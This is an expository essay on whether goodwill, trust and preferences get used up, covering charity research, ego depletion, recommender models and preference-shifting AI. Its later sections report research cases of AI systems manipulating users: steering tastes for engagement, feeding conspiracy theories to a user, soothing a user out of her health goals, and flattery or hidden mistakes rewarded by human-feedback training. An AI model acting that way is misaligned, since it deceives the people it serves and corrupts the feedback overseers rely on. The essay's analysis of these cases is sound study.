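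A survey would show the same decline in trust in both cases, but only the $1.60 is the kind of loss the commons model describes, because it falls on people who had good reason to trust and on a company that did nothing wrong. Users who could tell the two assistants apart would save the $2 without losing the $1.60.

People commonly trust AI systems too much or too little. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of the risks when people work with AI, describes users who approve recommendations without checking them and others who reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once. Misplaced trust can also spread in the model in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, where people who see their peers using AI without checking it become more likely to do the same, so checking can collapse across a whole group.

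By this standard, the German quiz probably did more good than harm. Its readers did little better than random guessing among the four possible answers, so they had reason to worry more than they did. Whether they should have trusted the *Süddeutsche* less depends on how many fakes get past its editors, which the study didn't measure. On eBay, leaving after one bad purchase is a mistake if most other sellers are reliable and easy to find, but sensible otherwise.

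The objection has limits, since people can be right to withhold trust and still be worse off for having to. In the apple example with twenty firms, buyers expect a quality of 33 and get 33. Nobody is deceived, but the firms earn little more than half of what they could have earned by keeping quality high. Customers in Tirole's corrupt trade are also right to be suspicious, but if they trusted newcomers, honesty would pay and most newcomers would be honest.

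## Generosity and public spirit: does use drain them or build them?

In Tirole's corrupt trade, customers would have to trust newcomers before newcomers had any reason to be honest. The sociologist Diego Gambetta held a similar view of trust in general. Allegra Lab's *Trust* quotes his view that trusting people can produce the behaviour that seems to be needed first, which would mean that people create trust partly by using it.

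Several well-known economists take nearly the opposite view, describing generosity and public spirit as scarce and easy to waste. The disagreement matters to anyone who relies on goodwill. A charity, for example, should ask for help sparingly if use drains generosity, but asking too little could weaken generosity that grows with use.

### What the original texts claim

In 1954, the Cambridge economist Dennis Robertson gave a lecture called "What Does the Economist Economize?" and answered that it was love. He argued that policies that rely on self-interest wherever possible spare society's limited supply of altruism. Kenneth Arrow made a similar case in 1972, in reply to Richard Titmuss's defence of unpaid blood donation. He wanted to reserve ethical demands for situations where the price system fails, and did not wish to "use up recklessly the scarce resources of altruistic motivation".

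In *Why Economists Should Re-engage with Political Philosophy* (2013), the political philosopher Michael Sandel reads both Arrow and Robertson as treating virtue like a fossil fuel, whose supply shrinks with every use. This reading fits Arrow's words better than Robertson's. In a longer extract in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2020), Robertson explains economising as "full and thrifty utilization", a phrase that Sandel's quotation leaves out. Something can also be scarce without shrinking through use, like the hours in a day, so Robertson may have meant only that people have a limited amount of love to give at any one time.

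In *Against Parsimony* (1984), the economist Albert Hirschman described trust and public spirit as moral resources. Unlike scarce goods, they can grow with use and wither without it, like the ability to speak a foreign language. But he thought this growth had limits, and that a society that relies too heavily on public spirit will find it scarce again.

In the edited collection *Trust*, Gambetta (1988) applied Hirschman's idea to trust and explained why disuse does so much harm. People who distrust everyone avoid the dealings that might prove them wrong, so their distrust can last even when it is mistaken.

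Sandel compares virtue to a muscle that exercise strengthens, and cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts. He also asks whether a couple would do better to ask little of each other to save their love for later. The answer is plainly no, but the example is weaker evidence than it looks, since couples may ask a lot of each other because they are already close, rather than become close by asking.

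### Four claims about a stock

These views are easier to test as claims about a stock. Call people's willingness to help V, and the number of requests they get each month u. If use only subtracts, V falls by some amount with each request, and may or may not grow back. If use only adds, V changes each month by

au − δV

where a is what each request adds and δ is the share that fades through disuse. This is the same equation as the one for shared knowledge that people build up by solving problems themselves.

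One simple way to write Hirschman's view is to add a cost that rises faster than the number of requests:

au − bu² − δV

If a = 20, b = 2 and δ = 0.5, V settles at 40u − 4u². It is zero with no requests, peaks at 100 with five requests a month, and falls back to zero at ten. V settles at 64 both for people who get two requests a month and for people who get eight, but a third request each month would raise it to 84 for the first group, while a ninth would cut it to 36 for the second. A charity that measured only how generous people are now couldn't tell whether asking more often would make them more or less generous.

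Robertson's words could also describe a fixed budget that renews each month or year. A gift to one cause would then leave less for others in the same period but have no effect on the next. Like attention, generosity would be rivalrous but not depletable.

An experiment could distinguish between the four claims by randomly assigning people to receive no requests, a few or a great many for a year. An unrelated charity would then ask everyone for help. The table shows how, under each claim, the other two groups should respond compared with people who got no requests.

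| Claim | People asked a few times | People asked very often |
|---|---|---|
| The budget is fixed but renews | No difference | No difference |
| Use subtracts | Give somewhat less | Give much less |
| Use adds | Give somewhat more | Give much more |
| Use adds up to a point, then subtracts | Give more | Give less than people asked a few times |

The unrelated charity would have to wait until people's budgets had renewed before asking for money. Otherwise, a fixed budget would look like depletion. No published study seems to have done all of this for generosity. Studies of charitable appeals do parts of it, mostly by tracking what happens after a single large request.

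### Do disasters take money from other causes?

Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used American tornadoes to test the fixed-budget view. A deadly tornado creates a need that donors can't have planned for. If donors have a fixed sum to give, they can help the victims only by giving less to others, so their total giving won't change.

The researchers used tax records for 2002 to 2017, added up by ZIP code, and the paths of 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person. They concentrated on places in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, because people whose own houses had been damaged might give less for that reason alone. Their main equation was

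IHS(donations) = β₁ × IHS(deaths nearby) + β₂ × IHS(deaths elsewhere in the state) + controls

IHS, the inverse hyperbolic sine, behaves much like a logarithm but also works when there are no deaths. The controls include a constant for each ZIP code, so β₂ mainly reflects whether people in a ZIP code gave more in years when a tornado killed someone elsewhere in their state.

β₂ came to about 0.0028, which means that even twice as many deaths would raise donations by only about 0.2%. But Americans give away so much that this is a large sum. Deryugina and Marx calculate that each additional death increased donations by $2.21 million. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly $0.1 million to $4.3 million.

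Most of the deaths occurred in spring, usually in April or May, and the tax data cover whole years. If donors had given to tornado victims in May and then cut back by the same amount before Christmas, the data would have shown no increase. The increase makes a fixed annual budget unlikely, at least for these donors. Depletion could take longer, though, and the estimate doesn't show whether they gave less the following year.

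The researchers also checked whether other charities had lost donations. Donations to charities within 20 miles of a tornado's path rose by about $740,000 per death, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero at the 95% level. Charities elsewhere in the state, where the extra donors lived, showed no significant change. In an earlier version of the study, Deryugina and Marx estimated that donations increased by just over $1 million per death, and ruled out that more than 16% of the increase came at the expense of these charities.

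Donors might still have cut their gifts to charities in other states, which this comparison wouldn't detect. The tax records also cover only people who itemise their deductions. They are about 30% of households and make about 84% of individual donations, but they tend to be well off. Poorer families might be more likely to cut one gift to make another.

Political donations are missing too, because they aren't tax-deductible in the United States. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, while political donations fell by 18.8%. Some donors may have had a limited amount to give. But a disaster also pushes politics out of the news, and campaigns may hold back their appeals for a while. Six weeks is too short to tell whether donors cancelled their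 political gifts or only postponed them.

In a review cited by Deryugina and Marx, Gee and Meer call the evidence on whether people have a fixed altruism budget "decidedly mixed". Many laboratory experiments find that an opportunity to give to one charity reduces gifts to others. But participants often divide a small sum that the researcher has just given them, so the budget is fixed partly by design.

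### Gifts that arrive early

Fundraisers also worry that a big appeal only brings forward money that people would have given later. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) examined this using data from British accounts that work like current accounts but are reserved for giving to charity. The data showed when each donor gave and to whom. According to Deryugina and Marx, an earlier version of the study covered six appeals for major international disasters between June 2009 and July 2014.

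Gifts to the disaster appeals rose, and no later fall cancelled the increase. Gifts to other charities also rose at first but then dropped below normal, so over 20 weeks those charities neither gained nor lost.

This pattern is easy to misread. Suppose a donor normally gives £10 a month to a hospice. After an earthquake, the donor gives £30 to the appeal and, while logged in, sends the hospice £20. The next month, the donor gives nothing.

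| | Hospice, normal pattern | Hospice, after the appeal | Earthquake appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| Second month | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| Total | £20 | £20 | £30 |

Over the two months, the hospice received what it would have received anyway, and the appeal got £30 that neither would otherwise have received. A researcher who looked at only one month might conclude from the first that the appeal had made the donor more generous towards everyone, or from the second that it had exhausted the donor.

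After a large gift to earthquake victims, other charities received neither less over the whole 20 weeks, as they would if giving used up generosity, nor more, as they would if giving strengthened it like a muscle. The result is stronger evidence against depletion than against the muscle theory, because one gift is very little practice, and people who hold special accounts for charity may already have had plenty.

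Scharf and colleagues found that some of the satisfaction of giving, which economists call "warm glow", runs out. Their model can reproduce the pattern only if the warm glow from one gift can partly replace that from another, whether the gifts go to different charities or are made at different times. Someone who has just given to a hospice feels less need to give to it again next month. This is closer to a temporary drop in the desire to give than a permanent one.

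### Reminders that bring in gifts and drive donors away

Fundraisers may do more harm by asking repeatedly than by asking once for a large sum. *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2018) reports a field experiment with a charity in which reminders increased donations but also led more people to unsubscribe from the mailing list.

Whether such a reminder is worthwhile depends on what the lost subscribers would have given later. Suppose a charity sends one to 10,000 people and gets 20 extra gifts of $40, or $800. If an average subscriber would give another $4 over the coming years, the charity breaks even when 200 people leave because of the reminder. If 300 leave, it loses $400 overall, but anyone counting only this month's gifts would think the reminder had worked. The real break-even point is probably higher, since people who leave a mailing list would probably have given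 less than average.

When reminders drive subscribers away, the charity bears the loss itself, as a sole owner would. Reminders would create a commons problem if they also led people to leave other charities' lists or ignore their letters.

A second experiment suggests that subscribers may have left because they expected more requests, rather than because the reminders had used up their goodwill. Damgaard and Gravert (2015) registered the experiment for that summer in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*. The charity promised some people fewer requests in future, and Daniels reports in *Follow-Up Pitches Can Hurt Fundraising in the Long Run* that fewer of them unsubscribed.

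A promise about future emails can change what people expect, but it can't restore goodwill that earlier emails have used up. Damgaard and Gravert conclude that people anticipate the annoyance of later reminders. On this account, someone who unsubscribes is making a sensible decision about future email and may be as generous as ever. People might also stay subscribed because they like a charity that promises to leave them alone, so the experiment doesn't entirely rule out worn-out goodwill. Damgaard warned that such promises may not always work.

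Either way, the charity loses contact with these people, as an app does with users who turn off its notifications. If it mistakes lost contact for lost generosity, it might wait for goodwill to recover when it should be looking for another way to reach them.

### A fine that damaged goodwill

Robertson and Arrow advised relying on prices and saving people's goodwill for when nothing else would work. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini came close to testing this advice in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late to collect their children.

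The researchers recorded late arrivals for four weeks. Then six of the centres began charging 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, whenever a parent was at least ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. Over the next few weeks, lateness roughly doubled at the six centres, while the other centres saw no such increase. The six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed high for the remaining four weeks of the study.

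Sandel argues that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but once there was a charge, they treated the extra time as a service they were paying for. Gneezy and Rustichini considered this explanation and another that relies less on morality. In the second, parents didn't know before the fine what the centre would do to people who were often late. They inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and they still believed this after the centre withdrew the fine.

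On either explanation, the centres lost the parents' consideration while asking for less of it, since a parent who paid no longer had to feel bad. If goodwill survives disuse, twelve weeks of relying on money should have left it intact, and parents should have become punctual again when the fine ended. Hirschman's idea that public spirit weakens with disuse fits the direction of the change but perhaps not its speed, since few skills disappear in three weeks.

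The study can't show that the damage was permanent. If parents' consideration recovered with a half-life of 3.3 months, as willingness to answer the census seemed to, less than a fifth of the damage would have been undone in four weeks. Lateness would have fallen from twice its original level to about 1.8 times, which could easily be missed in a study of six centres.

Payment doesn't always backfire. Boston Review's *Giving Economists Their Due*, a reply to Sandel, defends Arrow by citing a large Swiss experiment by Goette and Stutzer in which free lottery tickets increased turnout at blood drives. But for this result to support Arrow's argument for economising on altruism, donors who gave blood for a ticket would also have to become more generous elsewhere, perhaps by volunteering more, because they had saved their altruism.

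A blood drive can also run short of donors without anyone having become less generous. In the United States, people who give whole blood have to wait eight weeks before giving again, so nearby drives compete for a pool of eligible donors that takes time to refill. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found in *Will There Be Blood?* (2012) that a substantial part of the extra turnout at American drives with rewards came from people who would otherwise have gone to neighbouring drives.

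### Willpower and the trouble with resource metaphors

Psychologists have tested a similar idea about willpower. According to the theory of ego depletion, all acts of self-control draw on one limited store, so resisting one temptation leaves less willpower for whatever comes next. Its supporters compared willpower to a muscle, mainly because muscles tire, but they also thought regular exercise might strengthen it over a longer period. The comparison can therefore support either side of the dispute about generosity, depending on the timescale.

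In the best-known early experiment, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998) sat hungry students in front of freshly baked chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes. Some were allowed only the radishes. Everyone then worked on a puzzle that, unknown to them, had no solution. Those who had resisted the biscuits gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for those who had eaten them.

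Many similar experiments followed. In 2010, Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect that large, if you randomly picked one person who had just used self-control and one who hadn't, the first would do worse about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Later, larger studies found that exerting self-control on one task had almost no effect on the next. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues reported an experiment that 23 laboratories ran with 2,141 people, following a plan fixed in advance. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which means a person who had just exerted self-control would do worse than one who hadn't about 51% of the time, where 50% is chance. Baumeister and Vohs, two leading supporters of the depletion theory, objected that the task was a poor test of it. Vohs then led another study,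 published in 2021, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, and its main analysis found an effect of 0.06. A 12-laboratory study by Dang and colleagues, published the same year, found a statistically significant effect, but of only 0.10.

Many early studies could report the same effect even though it is tiny or absent, partly because small experiments reach statistical significance only when their results are large. With 20 people in each group, the difference has to be at least 0.64 standard deviations. If researchers run hundreds of such experiments on an effect that doesn't exist, a few will pass that threshold by chance, and if journals publish mainly those, the average published effect will look large. The idea of a store of willpower probably also made the findings easier to believe, because it matches the everyday experience of tiredness.

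People do get tired, as they did in the surveys that lasted two hours or more. But the theory of ego depletion predicted that a few minutes of self-control would make people worse at an unrelated task, and the large studies could barely detect that effect. Leeper's account of survey refusals and the idea that one charity's appeals use up generosity that other charities need both depend on a similar effect, in which one request changes how people respond to unrelated ones. Researchers would need trials just as large, with plans fixed in advance, to establish either claim.

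## Preferences under recommender systems and AI assistants

When surveys or charities wear out people's goodwill, the loss is easy to describe because people answer or give less. It is much less clear what it would mean to use up a preference. A music service that plays jazz to someone who likes it doesn't necessarily make them like it less, and a company that records their choice takes nothing away from them. Another company can act on the same preference at the same time.

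Consuming something can still change what people want. Someone who hears jazz all day may be tired of it by the evening. Someone who hears it every morning may miss it when it stops, and someone else may acquire a lifelong taste for it. These effects are easy to confuse, but only the first is much like the depletion of a fish stock.

### Satiation, habit and lasting changes in taste

Recommender systems are programs that choose which songs, videos or posts each person sees, and their designers often treat tastes as fixed. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, instead allow for satiation, the temporary boredom that follows repetition. In their model, each item has a satiation level s that starts at zero and changes each round to

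γ(s + u)

where u is 1 if the system has just shown the item and 0 if not, and γ is the share of satiation that lasts into the next round. The person's enjoyment is b − λs, where b is how much they like the item when it is fresh and λ is how strongly satiation spoils it. The full model also includes random variation.

With b = 10, γ = 0.5 and λ = 4, a song played four times in a row gives enjoyment of 10, 8, 7 and 6.5. After three rounds without it, the next play gives about 9.5.

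A short-sighted recommender can overuse a favourite song, as a short-sighted owner overuses a fishery. Suppose a listener's favourite has b = 12 and another song has b = 9. A system that always plays whichever song the listener would enjoy most at that moment plays the favourite twice, for 12 and 10, and then either song for 9, for a total of 31. Playing the other song second gives 12, 9 and 11, for a total of 32. Liu and colleagues prove that the short-sighted rule is best when all the songs are alike, because the system then rotates through them.

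A hit song can be a small commons. If two radio stations have the same listeners, each gains from playing the song but bears only part of the loss when people get sick of it. But the underlying preference, b, is constant in this model, so playing the song too often doesn't deplete it.

Habit works in the opposite direction. In Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, a person's past use of something builds up a stock of "consumption capital", S. In the simplest version, the stock changes at the rate

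c − δS

where c is current consumption and δ is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. A larger stock makes further consumption more attractive. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later, and they apply this to music, television and religion as well as cigarettes.

The same equation describes public spirit that grows with use, but here a large stock may be bad for the person who has it. The equation can also produce a threshold. Suppose 10% of a video app user's stock fades each week, and a user with a stock of S wants to watch for 0.15S − 2 hours a week. At S = 40, they watch for 4 hours, which replaces what fades. At 44, they watch for 4.6 hours while 4.4 fade, so the habit grows. At 36, they watch for 3.4 hours while 3.6 fade, and the habit eventually disappears. Becker and Murphy use thresholds like this to explain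 why people tend to smoke either a lot or not at all.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990) estimate that a 10% price rise lasting one period cuts smoking by 3% in that period and by 1.5% in the next, after the price has returned to normal, so about half of the change carries over. They estimate that a permanent 10% rise cuts smoking by 4% at first and by 7.5% in the long run.

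They also found that people smoked slightly less before a price rise, as people who plan ahead would. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* calls the earlier evidence for such planning very fragile, but in its own test, which used tax increases that states had announced but not yet introduced, smokers did cut back in advance. People could form habits whether or not they plan ahead.

In Becker and Murphy's theory, a person's underlying preferences stay the same and only the stock changes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines preference more broadly, to include automatic likes and cravings, so a new habit would presumably count as a new preference. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters when someone claims that a product has changed what people want.

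The third effect is a change in taste that lasts after exposure stops. Choosing something can be enough to cause such a change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. Asking people about their preferences can also shape those preferences. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even when the figures are equivalent.

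A long break should help to distinguish the three.

| Effect | During heavy use | After a long break |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Wants it less | Wants it as much as at first |
| Habit | Wants it more | Desire fades towards its earlier level |
| Lasting change in taste | Comes to want something different | Still wants something different |

Clicks and viewing times are much less informative. Someone who watches videos for three hours every night may love them or be unable to stop. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour can't reveal both what people prefer and how rationally they pursue it unless we add assumptions.

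### A taste that follows what people see

A simple model shows why a lasting change in taste isn't depletion. Put a person's taste in films on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means slow and quiet and 1 means fast and loud. A recommender keeps showing films at s, and in each round the person's taste p changes by

a(s − p)

If p starts at 0.3, s is 0.8 and a is 0.1, the person's taste moves to 0.35 after one round and to about 0.63 after ten. If satisfaction is 1 minus the distance between the person's taste and the film, it rises from 0.5 to about 0.83 over those ten rounds, even though the recommender shows the same kind of film throughout. Nobody has taken anything from the person, and a company that measured only satisfaction would think its recommendations had improved.

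Now a second service starts showing the same person films at 0.2, with equal strength. The two pulls balance when

0.1(0.8 − p) + 0.1(0.2 − p) = 0

so the person settles at 0.5. Satisfaction with each service is then 0.7, whereas either service alone would eventually have reached 1. The services do get in each other's way. If the first pulls twice as hard, the person moves to 0.6, which suits it better and its rival worse. If both pull twice as hard, the person stays at 0.5 and the extra effort achieves nothing, much as advertisers waste messages when they all shout.

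The two services are competing over the direction of the person's taste. Neither has used it up, and the person may want to watch just as many films as before. If both services close, the taste in this model stays at 0.5, so a break restores nothing. If we added a pull back towards the original 0.3, the taste would recover, much as a habit fades. Only measuring people after the exposure ends can show whether real tastes have such a pull and how strong it is.

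### AI systems that can change what they try to satisfy

The recommender in that example showed the same films whatever happened. A more capable system might choose films for their effect on the person's taste. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. A system trained to maximise engagement over a long period can therefore do better by moving people towards those tastes, even if nobody intends it to.

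*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on simulated users, whose tastes drifted towards whatever the recommender made convenient. One recommender considered only the user's next choice, and another planned ahead. A third also planned ahead, but received extra credit for content that would have suited the users' original tastes, or the tastes they would have developed from seeing random content. The table shows how well each recommender's choices scored by three standards.

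| Recommender | By users' current tastes | By their original tastes | By tastes after random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with extra credit | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead increased engagement by 31%, but the resulting choices had almost no value when judged by the users' original tastes. The extra credit largely solved this problem but reduced engagement by 30%. The researchers call that reduction a "slight expense", though it might be a large one for a company that sells advertising.

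The simulation shows that such an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is on real platforms. The researchers deliberately built a setting in which changing people's tastes would be rewarded, and they expect real users to change in more complicated ways.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) asks what an AI system should aim for if it can change the preferences it serves. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who dislikes them. The first one scores −100 but turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. Measured against a score of 0 for showing him nothing, ten rounds of conspiracy theories score 800 if each is judged by Bob's opinion at the time, and −1,000 if all are judged by his original opinion.

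An owner's patience therefore has a different effect here than in a fishery, where an owner who cares more about the future leaves more fish in the sea. A patient AI system has more time to make up for the satisfaction lost by changing someone's preferences. Suppose the change lowers satisfaction by 30 points at first and then adds 1 point per round. A system that looks 20 rounds ahead will leave the person alone, while one that looks 50 rounds ahead will make the change. Carroll and colleagues prove, for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences, that a system that looks far enough ahead will make the change if the person's average satisfaction would be higher in the long run.

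A short horizon is also unsafe, because a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click but reduces trust later. Short tests of advertising also miss later losses, because they end before most of the annoyed listeners have left.

### Damage compared with what?

Fisheries scientists can measure damage against K, the stock that would exist if nobody fished. Preferences have no obvious equivalent, because people's tastes also change as they age, meet new people and try whatever is available.

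In the film example, the size of the recommender's effect depends on what the outcome is compared with. The person's taste reached 0.63 after ten rounds, about 0.3 higher than where it began. If they would otherwise have watched a random mix of films averaging 0.5, their taste would have reached 0.43 anyway, so the recommender's effect was about 0.2. If they would otherwise have used the rival service, their taste would have fallen to 0.23, so the effect was about 0.4.

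The 2022 simulation used random content to represent how tastes would change "naturally". Its designers ideally wanted to know how tastes would develop in people who could see and consider everything, but no such people exist. Random content isn't neutral, because somebody has decided what there is to choose from. In the simulation, random content also moved users' tastes, but in the opposite direction from the other recommenders.

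In later work, Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for an AI system and find a flaw in each. One aim is to serve people's original preferences. Under that aim, if someone already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns what they want, the AI should keep them believing and draw them back if they begin to have doubts. Serving original preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The AI encourages him, he becomes one and hates it, and the AI keeps encouraging him because that is what he originally wanted.

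Serving people's final preferences has the opposite fault, since it allows the AI to change what people want to whatever is easiest to provide. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human feedback comes close to serving final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get better ratings by flattering them or hiding its mistakes.

The most cautious of the eight aims lets an AI act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. To apply even this rule, someone must still decide what "doing nothing" means, because a search engine or video site that did nothing would show no results.

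Kanwal and Tran would allow AI systems to influence people within limits on the speed and total amount of change. They measure the change against a baseline that depends on the setting. For an educational AI, the baseline might be what a human tutor would do. They accept that leaving people alone is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change.

Another of their proposed limits is that an AI should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This partly avoids the problem, because factual beliefs can be checked against a standard outside the person and tastes can't. The limit would rule out much of what happened to Bob, but not the film recommender, which changed someone's taste without giving them false information. Anyone who calls that change damage has already judged which taste was better.

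### Do AI assistants make people want more of them?

The numbers so far come from models and simulated users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment with real people. The researchers randomly varied how strongly an AI tried to form a relationship with its user, from actively avoiding one to seeking one.

People who talked to relationship-seeking AI were 5.83 percentage points (likely range 3.20 to 8.46) more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people whose AI avoided a relationship. The effect was greatest when the AI was only moderately relationship-seeking.

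Another sign of attachment was whether people said goodbye to the AI. On average, relationship-seeking AI made no statistically significant difference to this, partly because people also said goodbye unusually often to the AI that tried hardest to avoid a relationship.

The researchers also looked for signs that demand for AI companionship might be self-reinforcing. People who felt more distress at being separated from the AI were more likely to want AI companionship later, and the link was stronger when the AI was relationship-seeking. This evidence is only correlational. Lonely people might both miss the AI more and want more companionship from it, whether or not it is relationship-seeking.

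These results are the opposite of what depletion would predict, because the more engaging systems made people want AI company more. But the main comparison was between kinds of AI, not between heavy and light use of the same one. People also don't always do what they intend. To tell whether such a change is a habit or a lasting taste, researchers would have to see what people want after several months without the AI.

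An older experiment did test a break, though from a social network rather than an AI assistant. Kanwal and Tran describe how people randomly chosen to give up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Allcott, Braghieri and their colleagues, who ran the experiment, also found that these people still used Facebook less once they were free to return. A fading habit would explain this better than an appetite exhausted by heavy use, because several weeks off should have restored the appetite, although some people may have discovered that they were happier without Facebook.

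Kanwal and Tran also cite a much larger experiment, in which Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw and the emotions in their own posts shifted. The sample was so large that, if Facebook had divided it into two equal groups, a difference of just 0.005 standard deviations would have been statistically significant. Moreover, the experiment measured the emotions people expressed, which can change from hour to hour without any change in taste.

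### What could run down: variety and independence

The commons model fits better when the resource belongs to a whole population rather than one person, and variety of preferences could be such a resource. Suppose five people have tastes in films of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and one service shows them all films at 0.5. With a again at 0.1, their tastes lie between 0.36 and 0.64 after ten rounds. Four of the five are more satisfied than before and the fifth is equally satisfied, so none has a reason to complain, but a director who makes films for people at 0.9 has lost an audience.

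Variety in people's tastes passes two of the tests for a commons fairly well. When one service narrows those tastes, it leaves less variety for everyone else who depends on it, and nobody can keep other companies from influencing the public's tastes. The incentive is also typical of a commons, because a company that steers people towards popular content saves the cost of catering to unusual tastes, while the loss of variety falls mostly on others.

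The evidence is thinner here. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which recommender systems made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied overall, and other research in which access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made it less diverse as a group. Both findings concern what people consume or produce, not what they prefer. Neighbours who all use the only supermarket in town will buy similar food even if their tastes differ. Researchers could test whether preferences themselves had become less diverse by later offering everyone the same wide choice and checking whether people who had used these systems still chose more alike than a comparison group.

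Companies can use people's preferences without making them less varied. A recommender that helped each person explore an unusual interest would increase variety. As with poor advertisements, the content matters more than the quantity, so limiting how many recommendations people see would be a clumsy remedy.

A sole owner might even be worse for variety than competition. If two services divide the public in half, and one shows films at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, people's tastes settle at those two values. The standard deviation of tastes is then 0.3, slightly more than the 0.28 of the original five people. Only two distinct tastes remain, but that is one more than a single service would have left.

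The independence of people's preferences is a better candidate. Preferences act as a check on companies because customers can leave a service they dislike and raters can mark down a bad answer. That check weakens when a system has shaped the tastes of the people who judge it. In the film example, satisfaction rose from 0.5 to 0.83 because the judge's tastes had changed. New feedback may not reveal the problem because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories once he believes in them.

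Shared influence also reduces how much we can learn by asking many people. If the errors in n people's judgements have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With no correlation, 1,000 raters count as 1,000. With a correlation of 0.01, they count as about 91, and with a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 10. A company that hired another thousand raters from the same population would gain almost nothing.

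Independence of this kind resembles the naivety of people in psychology experiments, which one laboratory can spoil for the next. Users of a popular assistant may learn from it what a good answer looks like. If they later rate a rival's answers, their ratings may be biased, and the first company doesn't bear the consequences. The rival can't easily avoid these users when most potential raters already use the popular assistant. Independent raters will be scarce if newcomers start using the same assistants before anyone asks for their opinion.

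People's judgements lose independence mostly through exposure to the systems, not through rating them, so limiting how many ratings people give would do little to protect that independence. The size of the loss is unknown. A company could measure it by randomly assigning people to use one of two assistants for a month, then asking them to rate unlabelled answers from both. If each group favoured the assistant it had used, familiarity would have biased its judgement. Repeating the test a few months later would show how quickly independence returns.

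### Desires that people would rather not have

The economist David George offers another account of what goes wrong, which doesn't depend on anything being depleted. *Unpreferred Preferences* (George, 2001) argues that markets change people's preferences for the worse too often and for the better too seldom, because the law recognises no property rights in a person's preferences. "Worse" here means worse in the person's own judgement. A smoker who wishes they didn't want cigarettes has a second-order preference, which is a preference about their own preferences. Shops respond to the smoker's desire for cigarettes but not to the wish to stop wanting them. George's book *Preference Pollution* (2001) applies this argument to gambling, credit and entertainment, among other things.

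For example, an advertisement for a betting app gives someone an urge to gamble. They bet, and their enjoyment makes up for the money they lose. The app makes $20, but they would have paid $30 never to have had the urge, so the overall loss is $10. The app had no reason to avoid this loss, just as a factory has no reason to limit smoke that costs it nothing. Conversely, a theatre may do too little to teach people to love opera, because rival theatres can sell tickets to the same people.

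In Becker and Murphy's theory, by contrast, people foresee how a habit will grow before they choose to begin it, so they have already counted the harm to themselves. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* explains that, on this view, the government should regulate an addictive product only because of the harm it does to others. George would also count the burden of having an unwelcome desire. That seems right at least for the betting advertisement, since the person who chose to place the bet had no choice about the urge.

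George traces the problem to missing rights, as economists do for open-access fisheries. But a new urge to gamble adds to a person's desires instead of depleting them, so pollution is the better comparison. The main question is which desires companies create, rather than how often they use existing ones.

George also argues that the problem has grown, as people increasingly judge success by market performance and buy more of what they once made for themselves. Those trends would give companies more influence over what people want, but they don't show that people now dislike more of their own desires. Researchers could test that by asking similar questions over many years.

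The account has one clear advantage over the commons model, because it lets people judge changes by their own standards instead of an outsider's baseline. It works well for a gambler who keeps wishing the urge would go away. But second-order preferences can change too. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The AI has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content about it.

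Alice might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her request. But if we judged only the end result, we would find nothing wrong by George's standard, because she has no unwanted desires left. Franklin and colleagues suggest that we should also consider how people want their preferences to be formed. People might welcome change through learning, for instance, but object to change through methods they can't notice. It would help to ask Alice about this beforehand, because afterwards the AI would already have shaped her judgement. George's standard is therefore most useful while people still have some independence from the systems that influence them.

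## Who bears the harm when people are the resource

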